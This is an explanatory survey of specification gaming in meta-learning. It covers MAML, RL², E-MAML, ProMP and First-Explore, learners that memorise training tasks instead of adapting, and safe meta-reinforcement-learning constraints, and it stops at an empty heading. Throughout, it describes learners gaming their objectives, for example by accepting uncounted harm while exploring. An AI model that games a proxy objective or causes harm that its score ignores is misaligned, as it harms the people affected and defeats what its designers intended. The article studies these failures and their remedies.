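# Specification gaming when a learner is scored on its own adaptation

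## What does it mean to score a learner on its own adaptation?

Meta-learning, or "learning to learn", is machine learning in which engineers train a system to pick up new tasks quickly instead of fitting it to one task. The system is trained on many related tasks. On each one, it adapts by gathering a little data and using it to change its parameters or memory, then continues with the task. Some or all of its score depends on how it performs after adapting.

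Researchers first scored learners on their own adaptation in small problems, such as recognising an animal from a handful of photographs. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Hoppmann and Scholz, 2026) traces the approach from these problems to DeepMind's Adaptive Agent, a large general-purpose game-playing system. Researchers now apply it to language models that revise their own instructions between attempts. An action still counts for the reward it brings, as it does under an ordinary objective, but it can also count for how it changes the learner. Engineers want this second effect because it leads a system to explore well, but it also gives the system more ways to score well without doing what anyone intended.

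### Two loops and an update rule

*A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Beck, Vuorio and colleagues, 2023) explains the set-up with a robot chef. Every kitchen is different, and much of what the robot needs is hidden in cupboards and drawers. Training the robot from scratch in each customer's home would be slow and possibly dangerous. The maker instead trains it in many practice kitchens, with the aim that it will learn its way around a new one quickly.

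The robot arrives with parameters θ and gathers data D in a particular kitchen. The update rule U turns these into new parameters, θ' = U(θ, D). The inner loop is everything that happens in one kitchen (looking around, updating, cooking). The outer loop runs across kitchens. After a batch of them, the training algorithm adjusts θ, and in some designs U, according to how the inner loops turned out. Beck and colleagues call the robot's whole stay in one kitchen a trial, which can contain several episodes, each a new attempt from a fresh start.

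Suppose that on its first evening the robot can either cook a plain meal worth 3 points without knowing where anything is, or empty every cupboard onto the floor. Emptying the cupboards ruins dinner and loses 20 points, but afterwards the robot knows where everything is and can cook a meal worth 10 points every evening. The better choice depends on which evenings are scored.

### Adapting by gradient steps, and adapting in memory

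Model-agnostic meta-learning, or MAML, is the standard design in which adaptation means gradient descent. Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, fixed the update rule in advance and trained only the starting point. On task i the learner gathers data with θ, estimates its loss L_i (in reinforcement learning, the expected reward with a minus sign), and takes a step downhill of size α:

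θ'_i = θ − α ∇L_i(θ)

It then gathers fresh data with θ'_i. The outer loop, with its own step size β, moves the starting point so as to lower the loss of the updated parameters:

θ ← θ − β ∇ Σ_i L_i(θ'_i)

The outer gradient is the derivative of the loss at θ'_i with respect to θ, so computing it requires differentiating through the inner step. The outer objective does not include the loss at θ itself. A starting point θ is good if one inner step from it leads to parameters with low loss.

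Atamuradov (2025), in *Evaluating Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning on MetaWorld ML10 Benchmark*, trained a simulated robot arm this way on tasks such as opening doors and closing drawers, with one inner step per task. In all 300 rounds of the outer loop, the average policy loss was above zero before the inner step and below zero after it. The starting policy never solved the tasks without adaptation, and the objective didn't require it to. On two of the test tasks, opening a drawer and placing an object on a shelf, second and third inner steps helped little or made performance worse. Training had scored performance only after the first step. The final success rates were low (21.0% on training tasks, 13.2% on new ones), so the experiment is better evidence of what the objective rewards than of how well the method works.

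*RL²* (Duan, Schulman and colleagues, 2016) instead puts the adaptation in the memory of a recurrent neural network, a hidden state that the network carries from one time step to the next. At every step the network receives the current state of the environment, its own last action, the resulting reward, and a flag that marks the end of an episode. The weights θ stay fixed for the whole trial, while the hidden state changes constantly, persists across episodes, and resets only when a new task begins. U here is the rule by which the network updates its hidden state in response to new experience. The outer loop, an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm, finds this rule by adjusting the weights, so nobody writes it by hand.

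The outer objective in RL² is the total discounted reward over the trial, including the early steps when the agent is still learning the task. In one experiment, Duan and colleagues placed the agent in a random maze that stayed the same for several episodes. The agent gained 1 point for reaching the target and lost 0.04 for each time step and 0.001 for each bump into a wall. The best strategy is to search the maze efficiently in the first episode and then go straight to the target in the rest. Searching increases the total reward only if enough episodes remain to make up for the points lost during the search.

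The length of the trial therefore matters a good deal. On small random decision problems with trials of ten episodes, RL² earned 156.2 points against 150.2 for the best hand-designed algorithm. With a hundred episodes it fell behind, 1,913.7 to 1,973.9. Duan and colleagues attribute the advantage in short trials to RL² exploiting what it has learned sooner, since ten episodes are too few to learn the environment properly. They suspect the deficit in long trials comes from a harder optimisation problem in the outer loop.

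### Four ways to keep score

Let R(θ) be the reward a learner earns on a task with parameters θ, let L be some measure of its error, and let E stand for the average over tasks and over the luck of the data. Four objectives recur in this literature:

- the post-adaptation score, E[R(U(θ, D))]
- the whole-life score, E[reward during adaptation + reward after it]
- the improvement score, E[R(U(θ, D)) − R(θ)]
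- the learning-progress reward, r_t = L(θ_{t−1}) − L(θ_t), paid at every step t

Beck and colleagues cover the post-adaptation and whole-life scores with a single formula, which adds up the returns from episode K onwards in a trial whose episodes are numbered from 0 to H − 1. When K = 0, every episode counts, which is the RL² objective apart from details of discounting. When K is above zero, the returns from the first K episodes don't count, so the learner can use those episodes to explore. The simplest version of MAML has K = 1 and H = 2, so the learner learns from the first episode and is scored on the second.

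The table below shows the robot chef's scores with one evening of adaptation and one evening after it. The improvement column uses the first evening as the "before" measurement.

| First evening | Post-adaptation | Whole-life | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cook a plain meal | 3 | 6 | 0 |
| Empty the cupboards | 10 | −10 | 30 |

The post-adaptation score measures only the second meal, so it doesn't penalise the robot for ruining the first dinner or for any other damage along the way. Beck and colleagues observe that a free exploration period allows more risk-taking but wastes resources when the risks come true. The original MAML also gives early actions no direct credit for producing useful data, which a later variant, E-MAML, corrects with an extra gradient term. The score can also leave out how fast the learner adapts. Hoppmann and Scholz argue that test performance after adaptation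 is often not enough to characterise how well a system adapts, and they define adaptation speed separately, as the slope of the loss curve over the inner steps.

The whole-life score does count the dinner against the robot, but that loss matters less the longer the robot stays. If the robot cooks on four later evenings instead of one, emptying the cupboards earns 20 points in total and plain cooking earns 15, which reverses the ranking. However, the score does not separate learning from competence. A robot that already cooked well and learned nothing could match one that started badly and learned a lot. The score also leaves out whatever the knowledge is worth after the trial ends.

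An improvement score leaves out the learner's absolute level of performance. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) chose this score deliberately in *Learning to Self-Evolve*, where they trained a language model to rewrite the instructions it works under. They compare an edit that lowers accuracy from 80% to 70% with one that raises it from 30% to 60%. The harmful edit scores higher if only the resulting accuracy counts (0.7 to 0.6), but lower if the change in accuracy counts (−0.1 to +0.3).

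In their setting, rewarding improvement and rewarding post-edit accuracy push the model in the same direction on average. The starting accuracy is fixed before the model makes its edit, so subtracting it lowers the reward for every possible edit from that start by the same amount and leaves the expected gradient unchanged. The subtraction does remove noise that comes from some starting points being easier than others. On a test of writing database queries, the version trained with the improvement reward reached 67.3%, against 63.0% for a version trained on post-edit accuracy with a standard baseline. The equivalence depends on the learner having no control over its starting score.

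A learning-progress reward arrives during adaptation, before any final result exists. *Automated Curriculum Learning for Neural Networks* (2017) describes one such signal, "prediction gain", which is the change in a network's loss on a training example from just before to just after it trains on that example. An algorithm that picks the next training material can use this as its reward. If a robot chef's error is the number of utensils it would look for in the wrong place, it is rewarded as soon as it opens a cupboard and learns where a utensil is, whether or not it makes dinner.

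In *Signed Compression Progress on a Sealed Audit is Goodhart-Resistant*, Mittal and Gupta (2026) point out that these rewards add up to L(θ_0) − L(θ_T), the error at the start minus the error at the end, because each intermediate loss is added once and subtracted once. Over a full run, the learning-progress reward therefore equals the learner's total improvement, provided two conditions hold. First, a rise in error must lower the reward by as much as an equal fall would raise it. Second, L must be the same measure throughout, computed on a fixed test distribution that the learner cannot choose, alter or inspect. Mittal and Gupta call this a sealed audit. Prediction gain fails the second condition because the example it measures changes at every step.

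Real systems often fall between these types. In *Meta-TTL* (Lou, Chen and colleagues, 2026), one language model plays a text adventure several times, and a second model rewrites the first one's instructions between attempts. An outer loop searches for better guidance for the second model. The session's score is a weighted average in which attempt k has weight k. Over six attempts, the last counts for about 29% of the total and the first for about 5%, so a poor first attempt lowers the score only a little.

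The declared goal and the quantity used in training can also differ. *Harness learning* trains one model to revise the harness, the scaffolding around a second model whose parameters stay fixed. *Harness Learning Enables Generalizable Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) defines the goal as held-out performance after several rounds of revision, but training rewards each revision for its own immediate result. A revision that brought no immediate improvement but made a later revision possible would serve the goal but earn no reward for doing so.

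Who computes the reward is a separate question. Chen and colleagues distinguish their work from self-rewarding methods, in which a model supplies its own reward signal, and they describe a related technique that rewards answers by majority vote among the model's own attempts. Under majority vote, a model that gave the same wrong answer every time would be rewarded for it, but that failure doesn't involve adaptation. *Learning to Self-Evolve* scores an update to the model's instructions. The model answers a fixed set of held-out problems under the new instructions, and its answers are checked against known solutions. A system can also grade its own answers after its own update, but the two weaknesses are separate, and accurate outside grading removes only the one that comes from self-grading.

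### When is it gaming?

*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines the term as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. In a familiar case, a boat in a racing game raised its score by spinning in circles to collect "powerups" instead of following the track.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, make this precise with two reward functions. The proxy is what the designer wrote down, and the true reward is what the designer wants. The pair is hackable if there are two policies π and π' such that

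J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π') and J_true(π) > J_true(π'),

where J is the expected total reward. In words, some change of behaviour raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. Suppose a cleaning robot should clean three rooms of equal value but earns reward only for the attic. Cleaning the attic alone then beats cleaning the other two rooms by 1 to 0 on the proxy, and loses by 1 to 2 on the true reward. If the proxy covers the attic and the bedroom and omits only the kitchen, no such reversal exists.

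Calling an objective hackable is a weak criticism, though, because nearly every objective in this field will be. Skalse and colleagues prove that if every policy is allowed, including those that choose at random, then any two reward functions are hackable unless they rank all policies alike or one of them is constant. Hackability means only that some change of policy would raise the score while lowering the true reward. To call a particular behaviour gaming, one also has to know what the designer wanted.

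A learner can earn little reward while it is adapting well. In *Some Considerations on Learning to Explore via Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, Stadie, Yang and colleagues (2018) say that a meta-learner need not maximise reward while it is still adapting, and can instead gather whatever information best helps it update. One of their test environments is a grid of coloured tiles whose effects change from task to task. Some tiles give reward, some block the way and some kill the agent. An agent that gives up early reward to learn what each tile does is behaving as the researchers intended.

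So odd behaviour during adaptation is specification gaming only if the designer would reject it. Under the post-adaptation score, emptying the cupboards is good exploration in a simulated practice kitchen, where nobody is waiting for dinner and the designer cares only about what the robot can do afterwards. In a customer's home, the same actions raise the proxy from 3 to 10 but lower what the customer actually gets over the two evenings from 6 to −10, which fits the definition of Skalse and colleagues.

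Switching to the whole-life score would not always solve the customer's problem. Over a five-evening stay, emptying the cupboards earns a higher whole-life score, but most households would still object to finding their crockery on the floor. The points leave out something these households care about, so the true reward is not simply the whole-life total.

One weakness of the test is that designers do not always know in advance what they would reject. Someone who has never pictured the cupboards on the floor has no settled view about them, and may form one only after seeing it happen. A statement from the designers about what they wanted can decide the case. Without one, calling something gaming is a judgement about what they would have said.

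## Why would a learner accept harm while it is still adapting?

A learner will accept harm during adaptation if the harm yields useful information and the score doesn't count the harm. In an invented example, a learner gets one action in which to adapt. It can take a safe action, which earns 1 point and reveals nothing, or a probe, which loses 10 points and reveals which of two arms (levers, as on a slot machine) gives 5 points and which gives 0. It then picks one arm and keeps pulling it.

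A learner that has probed earns 5 points per pull, while one that played safe has to guess and earns 2.5 on average. The post-adaptation score counts only these pulls, so probing scores higher, and would still score higher if it lost 10,000 points. The whole-life score also counts the first action. With n later pulls, probing is worth 5n − 10 and playing safe is worth 2.5n + 1, so probing scores higher only if there are at least five pulls.

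| Later pulls | Whole-life score, safe action | Whole-life score, probe |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.5 | −5 |
| 4 | 11 | 10 |
| 5 | 13.5 | 15 |
| 10 | 26 | 40 |

The learner's settling on one arm matters here. If it could go on learning, a single pull would show which arm was good and lose 2.5 points on average. Playing safe and then trying an arm would be worth 5n − 1.5, more than the probe for every n. The post-adaptation score would still favour the probe, because probing avoids the 2.5-point loss and the points lost by probing aren't counted.

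### How training comes to reinforce the probe

Stadie and colleagues worked out what this means for gradient descent when they derived E-MAML, the variant of MAML that credits early actions for the data they produce. With θ, the data D and θ' = U(θ, D) as before, let τ be a trajectory (a run of states, actions and rewards) from after the update. Write π_θ(D) for the probability that parameters θ produce the data D. The expected reward after adaptation is then

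J(θ) = ∫∫ R(τ) π_θ'(τ) π_θ(D) dτ dD

The starting parameters enter twice. They determine how likely each batch of data is, and they are also the point from which the update starts. The product rule therefore gives two pieces:

∇J(θ) = ∫∫ R(τ) [π_θ(D) ∇π_θ'(τ) + π_θ'(τ) ∇π_θ(D)] dτ dD

Every gradient here is with respect to θ. For any probability π, ∇π = π ∇log π, and this substitution turns both pieces into averages that a program can estimate from samples:

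∇J(θ) = E[R(τ) ∇log π_θ'(τ)] + E[R(τ) ∇log π_θ(D)]

The left-hand term improves the updated policy, given the data already gathered. The right-hand term makes a way of gathering data more likely in proportion to R(τ), the return earned after the update. Neither term includes R(D), the reward earned while gathering the data. Those early rewards matter only as information that U uses to compute the new parameters.

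In the gamble, let p be the probability that the learner probes, and suppose it always reads the result correctly. The left-hand term is then zero, because p has no effect on what the learner does with the data. The derivative of the log-probability with respect to p is 1/p for the probe and −1/(1 − p) for the safe action, so the right-hand term comes to

p × 5 × 1/p − (1 − p) × 2.5 × 1/(1 − p) = 2.5

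This is positive at every value of p, so training pushes the learner towards probing every time. The calculation leaves out the loss of 10. Under the whole-life score, the same steps give 2.5n − 11, which is negative for four or fewer pulls.

Stadie and colleagues expected the right-hand term to make a policy more exploratory, but they call that interpretation an open question. The formula reinforces any early behaviour that precedes a high return, whether or not it is exploratory.

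### Why the original MAML lacked the data term

In theory, MAML's gradient should contain both effects, because its objective depends on the data the learner gathers. In *ProMP*, Rothfuss, Lee and colleagues (2018) traced the gap between theory and practice to how programs compute the gradient. Reinforcement learning programs usually sample trajectories and then differentiate a stand-in formula, built from the log-probabilities of the actions and the rewards that followed. This formula has the right first derivative, but MAML's outer loop differentiates through an inner gradient step, which requires a second derivative. The formula's second derivative is wrong because it holds the sampled trajectories fixed, although a different θ would have made different trajectories likely.

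As a result, the outer gradient had only the left-hand term, although nobody had decided whether early harm should count. MAML as implemented could learn to use data well but got no signal about which data to gather. In the gamble, training would push it neither towards the probe nor away from it.

ProMP restores the missing signal more precisely than E-MAML does. E-MAML credits a whole batch of early data with the later return, whereas ProMP credits early actions according to how closely the gradient from the early data aligns with the gradient that would raise reward after the update. Exact estimates of this alignment are very noisy, so ProMP drops the part of the second derivative that is hardest to estimate, which reduces the noise but adds some bias. On average, the exact estimator's gradients had a standard deviation about 60% higher than ProMP's.

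Rothfuss and colleagues compared the methods on a task where the goal was in one of four corners and the learner received reward only near it. The original MAML never learned to search. E-MAML wandered along long random paths and ended up slightly off target. The learner using ProMP's estimator visited each of the four corner regions and then reached the goal. On six simulated walking and running tasks, however, MAML and E-MAML did about equally well. Rothfuss and colleagues take this as a sign that E-MAML's way of assigning credit is too crude to help much.

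Gurumurthy, Kumar and Sycara (2019), in *MAME*, went further and used a separate policy for exploration. They argue that one gradient step often can't turn a policy that searches everywhere into one that heads straight for the goal. The exploration policy gathers data, which the update uses to train a small set of task-specific parameters by predicting the reward over the next 15 steps. A second policy uses those parameters to choose its actions. The exploration policy gets credit when the update it causes raises the second policy's return.

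MAME matched or beat the earlier methods on six benchmarks. In a task that required running at a set speed, its performance hardly changed when the learner gathered 2 trajectories instead of 20, while ProMP's got worse. With fewer trajectories, the learner has fewer chances to do harm, but the exploration policy still receives no penalty for the harm it does. Gurumurthy and colleagues also point out that a separate policy lets designers build in what they know about good exploration. In one test they trained this policy on the environment's rewards, and a designer could add a penalty for damage in the same way.

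### Zeroing the rewards in E-RL²

RL² needs a different change, because it adapts in memory and its usual objective already counts early rewards. Stadie and colleagues' version, E-RL², divides each trial into exploratory episodes and scored episodes. The network receives every reward as an input, as before. When the training algorithm computes the return from step i, though, it multiplies each reward r_j by a switch χ_j, which is 0 in an exploratory episode and 1 in a scored one:

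return from step i = Σ_{j ≥ i} γ^j r_j χ_j

Here γ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. In the gamble, the network would receive the 10-point loss as input and could use it to identify what had happened, but the training algorithm would adjust the weights as if the probe had lost no points.

The 2018 experiments tested both variants in Krazy World, the grid of coloured tiles with changing effects. Some tiles are slippery, some teleport the agent, some refill its energy, and locked tiles require a key. The agent sees only the nine squares around it. A goal tile gives 1 point without ending the episode, and one world can contain several. The researchers used 32 worlds for training and 64 for testing. In each test world, MAML and E-MAML made a single update, while RL² and E-RL² played three exploratory episodes and were scored on the fourth and fifth.

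E-MAML improved fastest over the first 10 million steps of training. E-RL² overtook it at around 14 million and finished best. MAML ended close to E-MAML but took much longer. RL² did comparatively badly and its results varied widely, so the researchers looked through its runs by hand. They found agents that reached one goal square and then stopped exploring, even though there could be more goals.

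The researchers also counted deaths. By their standard, an efficient agent should step on a deadly tile exactly once, learn what it is, and avoid it from then on. So they wanted some harm during adaptation, and an agent that never died might not have explored.

In a second set of tests, agents had to find their way through 20-by-20 mazes with a penalty for hitting walls. E-RL² solved many of the mazes, RL² and E-MAML solved them sporadically, and MAML typically learned only to avoid the walls. Both memory-based methods were slow to learn about the wall penalty. The zeroed rewards alone don't explain this, because RL² counted every collision and was also slow.

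### When counting the cost stops exploration

The obvious remedy is to count early losses, as RL² does, but the agents that stopped at one goal suggest that this can go wrong. *First-Explore, then Exploit* (Norman and Clune, 2023) explains that gathering information is worth the early losses only if the learner then uses it reliably, which an untrained learner doesn't do.

Suppose the gamble has ten later pulls, and that after probing the learner picks the good arm with probability q. Probing is then worth 50q − 10 and the safe action 26, so probing is better only if q exceeds 0.72. A beginner that ignores the result has q = 0.5 and earns 15 by probing. Training therefore makes it probe less, which gives it less practice at using the result, and it can end up never probing even though perfect play would earn 40. Under the post-adaptation score, probing is better as soon as q exceeds 0.5.

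Norman and Clune showed this on problems that look easy. In the simplest, the learner has 100 pulls on ten arms. The first arm always gives a reward of 0.5, and the others give rewards that differ from task to task and average 0. Four of five RL² runs learned to pull the first arm every time, for exactly 50 points, and the average over all five was 56.1. Thompson sampling, a standard hand-designed method, scored 123.3. When Norman and Clune cut the safe first arm's reward to 0, RL²'s average more than doubled, to 117.9.

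In another test, the learner moves across a 9-by-9 grid that hides eight objects worth between −4 and 2 points each. Stepping on an unknown object loses 1 point on average. One object in three has a positive value, averaging 1 point per visit, so a first visit gains points on average only if the learner can return to a good object more than three times. Over ten episodes, RL² and another whole-life method, VariBAD, learned to stay almost still and scored 0.2. In a more complex maze with treasures and traps, both learned to spin on the spot and scored exactly 0 in every run, and longer training did not help.

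First-Explore, Norman and Clune's own method, trains two policies. The exploit policy learns to earn as much as it can in one episode. The explore policy learns to produce episodes that help the exploit policy do better afterwards, and the reward it earns itself doesn't count. The researchers choose the number of exploratory episodes only after training, by testing which number gives the highest total reward. First-Explore earned 127.7 on the arms, 2.0 on the grid and 0.47 in the maze, where perfect play would earn at most 0.64. The whole-life score determines how long the learner explores but doesn't affect how it behaves while exploring. In the gamble, this procedure would rule out the probe if three pulls remained afterwards and allow it if ten did.

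Language agents show a milder version of the same trade-off. In *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, to make up to three attempts at a task and write a reflection after each failure. Their method, LaMer, credits each attempt with its own reward plus the rewards of later attempts, discounted by a factor of 0.6 per attempt. The table compares LaMer's success rates, in per cent, with those of the best method that trained the same model on single attempts.

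| Task | Single-attempt training: first try | Within three tries | LaMer: first try | Within three tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban (a box-pushing puzzle) | 41.6 | 44.1 | 42.4 | 55.9 |
| MineSweeper | 52.0 | 55.1 | 44.1 | 74.4 |
| Webshop (simulated online shopping) | 73.4 | 75.2 | 67.8 | 89.1 |

On MineSweeper and Webshop, LaMer traded some success on the first attempt for much more by the third. If a success scores 1 and a failure scores 0, its discounted score on MineSweeper is about 0.60, against 0.54 for the other method, so the objective rewards this trade. The best discount factor depended on the task. LaMer did better on MineSweeper at 0.9, which puts more weight on later attempts, and did best on Sokoban and Webshop at intermediate values such as 0.6.

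LaMer's score counts early reward, but this didn't suppress exploration as it did in Norman and Clune's tests. One likely reason is that a pretrained language model can already make some use of what it has just read, so its q in the gamble starts well above chance. Another may be that a failed attempt in LaMer's games mostly means a missed reward, with no penalty comparable to the loss of 10 points.

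### Is the sacrifice intended?

One reply is that designers want the learner to make this sacrifice. That is clearly true in Krazy World, where a death ends one episode for a simulated agent and affects nobody else. The reply also holds for real losses with a known limit. A restaurant that lets a new robot waste one evening's ingredients knows the most it can lose and can decide whether what the robot learns is worth that loss.

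The post-adaptation score doesn't limit how much the learner can lose while it is adapting. A designer might gladly accept a loss of 10 points from a probe and find a loss of 10,000 unacceptable, but the objective ranks the two cases identically. The missing limit does no damage if the designer has bounded the losses in some other way, such as by removing every dangerous action. Otherwise, the learner can cause losses that the designer would have refused.

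Training in simulation doesn't solve the problem either. The outer loop may run entirely in simulated kitchens, but a meta-learner is meant to adapt again in each new place, and it will explore there as it learned to in simulation. Ni and Kamgarpour (2026) study this kind of setting in *Constrained Meta Reinforcement Learning with Provable Test-Time Safety*. The agent can train freely on the training tasks but faces safety constraints on the test task, as it would in applications such as robotics and healthcare.

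Norman and Clune raise the same worry about their own method. Its explore policy does not avoid negative rewards, so penalising an unsafe action has little effect. They give the example of a chef robot trying a new recipe in a real home. The robot might endanger people or damage the kitchen even if its rewards registered the harm, because training would discard that penalty. Similarly, if a shopping agent treated its first attempt as practice outside the simulator, somebody would have to pay for a wrong order.

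### Constraining behaviour during adaptation

Norman and Clune suggest adding a safety penalty to the explore policy, so that it avoids danger while seeking information. They think such a learner could adapt more safely than an ordinary reinforcement learner because it would start with a strong tendency to avoid dangerous actions, but they did not test this.

Most work on safe meta-reinforcement learning instead sets a limit, usually on the expected total cost of a trajectory. Because this limit applies to an average, it can allow rare but severe harm. A robot that may break one plate per evening on average could break a hundred plates on one evening in every hundred and none on the others. *Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Information Space Reachability* (Li, Tang and Azizan, 2026) requires the learner to respect the limit in every state it visits, with high probability.

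Their method estimates a safety value for each possible action:

Q_h(s, u) = the probability of never breaking the limit after taking action u in state s

The state s includes both the learner's physical situation and its beliefs about which task it faces. The same movement can therefore be safe for a learner that knows the task and unsafe for one that doesn't. For example, a robot can reach quickly into a cupboard it has already seen but should open an unfamiliar one slowly. In practice, the system estimates a discounted form of the probability of staying safe. If the estimate for a proposed action is below 1 − δ, where δ is a small tolerance, the system replaces the action with one from a second policy trained only for safety. This filter operates from the first step in a new task, before the learner has adapted.

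Li and colleagues tested the method on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, with a speed limit. In one benchmark, the robot had to work out whether to run forwards or backwards, and faster running earned more reward. In the other, it had to match a target speed between 0 and 3 with the limit at 1.5, so about half the tasks rewarded it for exceeding the limit. PEARL, a standard meta-learning method with no safety mechanism, earned high rewards but often broke the limit. Adding a limit on expected cost to PEARL reduced violations, but they remained well above zero. The new method kept violations near zero and earned competitive rewards. It did about as well as PEARL when the target was within the speed limit, and gave up reward to stay within the limit when the target was above it.

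The evidence is limited to one simulated robot, two benchmarks and three training runs per method. In 2018, Stadie and colleagues urged the field to stop using HalfCheetah because a learner can master it in a few gradient steps. Li and colleagues also left out three earlier safe meta-learning methods after failing to get satisfactory performance from them within the same limit on interactions. Still, the comparison with the expected-cost version supports their main point that a limit on average cost can allow violations while the learner is working out which task it faces.

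Other work examines whether the protection holds in unfamiliar tasks. Ni and Kamgarpour take policies learned in training and refine them on the test task. They prove that this process stays safe and give a matching lower bound on how much data any such method needs. *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies learners that adapt without changing their parameters, and reports that its agents respect safety constraints even in tasks that differ substantially from those in training.

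Constraints also have drawbacks. A rule against losing more than 9 points at once would forbid the probe, and a learner that settles on one arm would then earn 2.5 per pull instead of 5, however many pulls remained. Li and colleagues' safety estimate also has to come from data that include violations, because a network trained only on safe outcomes has no basis for predicting unsafe ones. Those violations are acceptable in a simulator. Someone also has to specify the limit, which is easier for a running speed than for crockery on the floor.

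## Can a learner score well after adaptation without learning anything?

It can, if its starting parameters already solve the training tasks, because the score measures only performance after adaptation, not improvement from the start. A robot chef that trained in fifty practice kitchens might memorise their layouts and recognise each kitchen by its wallpaper. It would find every plate without searching and score at least as well as a robot that had learned to search. But it wouldn't know where to look in a customer's kitchen with unfamiliar wallpaper.

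### When one function solves every training task

Yin, Tucker and colleagues (2019) call this the memorization problem in *Meta-Learning without Memorization*. It can arise when a single function can solve all the tasks, because the outer loop can find that function and the learner then doesn't have to use the adaptation data. They call tasks mutually exclusive when no such function exists.

Suppose each task gives the learner one labelled photograph of each of two animals, then asks it to label more photographs of them 1 or 2. If cats and horses always have label 1, and dogs and cows always have label 2, a fixed function solves every task. If the designers shuffle the labels for each task, cats have label 1 in only half the tasks, and the learner must check the labelled photographs. The table shows the average accuracy of two learners that can tell all the animals apart.

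| Learner | Training, fixed labels | Training, shuffled labels | New animals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the labelled photographs | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Uses the labelled photographs | 100% | 100% | 100% |

With fixed labels, the learners get the same post-adaptation score, so the score doesn't favour the one that can adapt. In MAML, if the starting point θ already solves a task, the gradient of that task's loss is near zero at θ, so the inner step barely changes the parameters (θ' ≈ θ).

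Yin and colleagues define complete memorization as

I(ŷ; D | x, θ) = 0

where ŷ is the learner's prediction for an input x, and I is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The equation means that replacing D with another task's data would leave the predictions unchanged. This is harmful only when a good prediction needs D.

One experiment used Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters, and gave each character the same label in every task. Each task had twenty characters with one labelled example of each. The meta-learning method MAML labelled 99.2% of the training examples correctly before adapting. After adapting to new characters, it labelled 7.8% correctly, compared with 5% for random guessing.

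In another experiment, the learner had to judge how far an object in a picture had turned from its reference position. Nobody can work out an unfamiliar object's reference position from one picture, so the learner needs labelled examples. But with only 50 training objects, a network can memorise every reference position. In each training run, the network ended up either memorising or adapting. The networks that memorised had lower training error, probably because a network can memorise a position exactly but can only estimate it from 15 labelled pictures.

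### Limiting what the starting parameters can store

Shuffling labels is the simple remedy, but it doesn't suit every problem. Yin and colleagues give the example of a system that recommends medication, where each patient is a task and the patient's history is the adaptation data. The designers can't assign drugs to symptoms at random. A system that memorised its training patients could prescribe accurately for them while ignoring their histories, but fail to adapt to new patients.

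Their alternative starts from the fact that a function that solves every task without data has to store a lot of information about those tasks. They add a penalty to the outer objective:

average loss after adaptation + β × D_KL(q(θ) ‖ N(0, 1))

Training draws the value of each penalised parameter from a bell curve. q(θ) denotes these curves, and D_KL measures how far they are from a standard bell curve, N(0, 1). Storing a precise fact requires a narrow curve or one far from zero, and both raise the penalty. The penalty applies only to parameters that the inner loop does not change, so the part of the network that learns from D can be as complex as it needs to be. The weight β needs tuning, because too large a value stops the network from storing enough to do the task.

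On Omniglot, the penalty cut MAML's accuracy before adaptation to 5.0% and raised its accuracy on new characters to 83.3%. On the rotation problem, it lowered the test error from 5.39 to 2.26. Weight decay, a standard guard against overfitting, helped much less. For a learner that adapts by summarising the data, it lowered the error from 8.48 to 6.86, while the penalty lowered it to 2.89. On photographs from MiniImagenet, with one example per class, the penalty raised accuracy from 26.3% to 43.6%, only slightly above the 41.1% of a method that picks the most similar example.

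Yin and colleagues also tried a penalty that limits the information flowing from the input through the network, but this sometimes failed. They suspect that the network computed the answer before the bottleneck and passed only the answer through it. An answer takes few bits, so the penalty stayed low even though the network still didn't use the data. *Meta-Regularization by Enforcing Mutual-Exclusiveness* (Pan, Rajak and Shrivastava, 2021) addresses the same problem with a different penalty that gives designers more control over the flow of information during training.

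### When adaptation lowers performance

A learner can also use the data and end up worse. In *The effects of negative adaptation in Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning*, Deleu and Bengio (2018) used MAML to train two simulated robots to run at a target speed. One inner step usually raised the return, but it lowered the return significantly at target speeds between 0.6 and 1.1 for HalfCheetah and between 0.6 and 1.6 for the four-legged Ant, even though training had covered speeds in these ranges. The starting policy already did best at roughly these speeds, so the update had little room to improve it.

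The objective permits a policy to get worse on some tasks as it adapts, because it averages over tasks and never compares the adapted parameters θ' with the starting parameters θ. Suppose a policy earns 10 points at medium speed and 2 at slow and fast speeds, and one update brings it to 8 at all three. Its post-adaptation score is 8, even though it got worse at medium speed. Another policy that improves from 5 to 7 at every speed scores only 7.

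Deleu and Bengio proposed a constraint under which, on nearly all tasks, the update would very probably not lower the return. In early experiments, the constraint did not significantly reduce the problem. Another option is to reward improvement directly. SCoRe, a method for training language models to correct their own answers, does this.

Language models that keep written notes can have the same problem. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026), a model repeatedly condensed its experience of solving puzzles into a memory. In one test, its performance fell below its level with no memory. In another, where all the puzzles came from one family, it still solved exact repeats but failed on simple variations.

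Even when adaptation helps, a learner may not need to be trained for it. In *How Does the Task Landscape Affect MAML Performance?*, Collins, Mokhtari and Shakkottai (2022) compared MAML with ordinary training, which minimises the average loss with no inner loop. After either kind of training, the model was adapted to each new task with a gradient step. Earlier studies of image classification had sometimes found that dropping the inner loop from training made no difference, and Collins and colleagues worked out when it should make a difference.

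They studied linear regression with a mixture of easy tasks, which one gradient step nearly solves from far away, and hard tasks, on which gradient descent is slow. MAML starts closer to the solutions of the hard tasks, while ordinary training starts closer to those of the easy ones. If the hard tasks are much harder, but not impossibly hard, and there is enough adaptation data, then

excess error of ordinary training / excess error of MAML ≈ 1 + R²/r

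where R is the distance between the centres of the easy and hard solutions, and r measures how widely the hard solutions are spread. If R² is twice r, ordinary training leaves three times as much error. If the hard solutions are widely scattered or close to the easy ones, the ratio is near 1 and training with an inner loop gains little.

### Why fixed habits can come first

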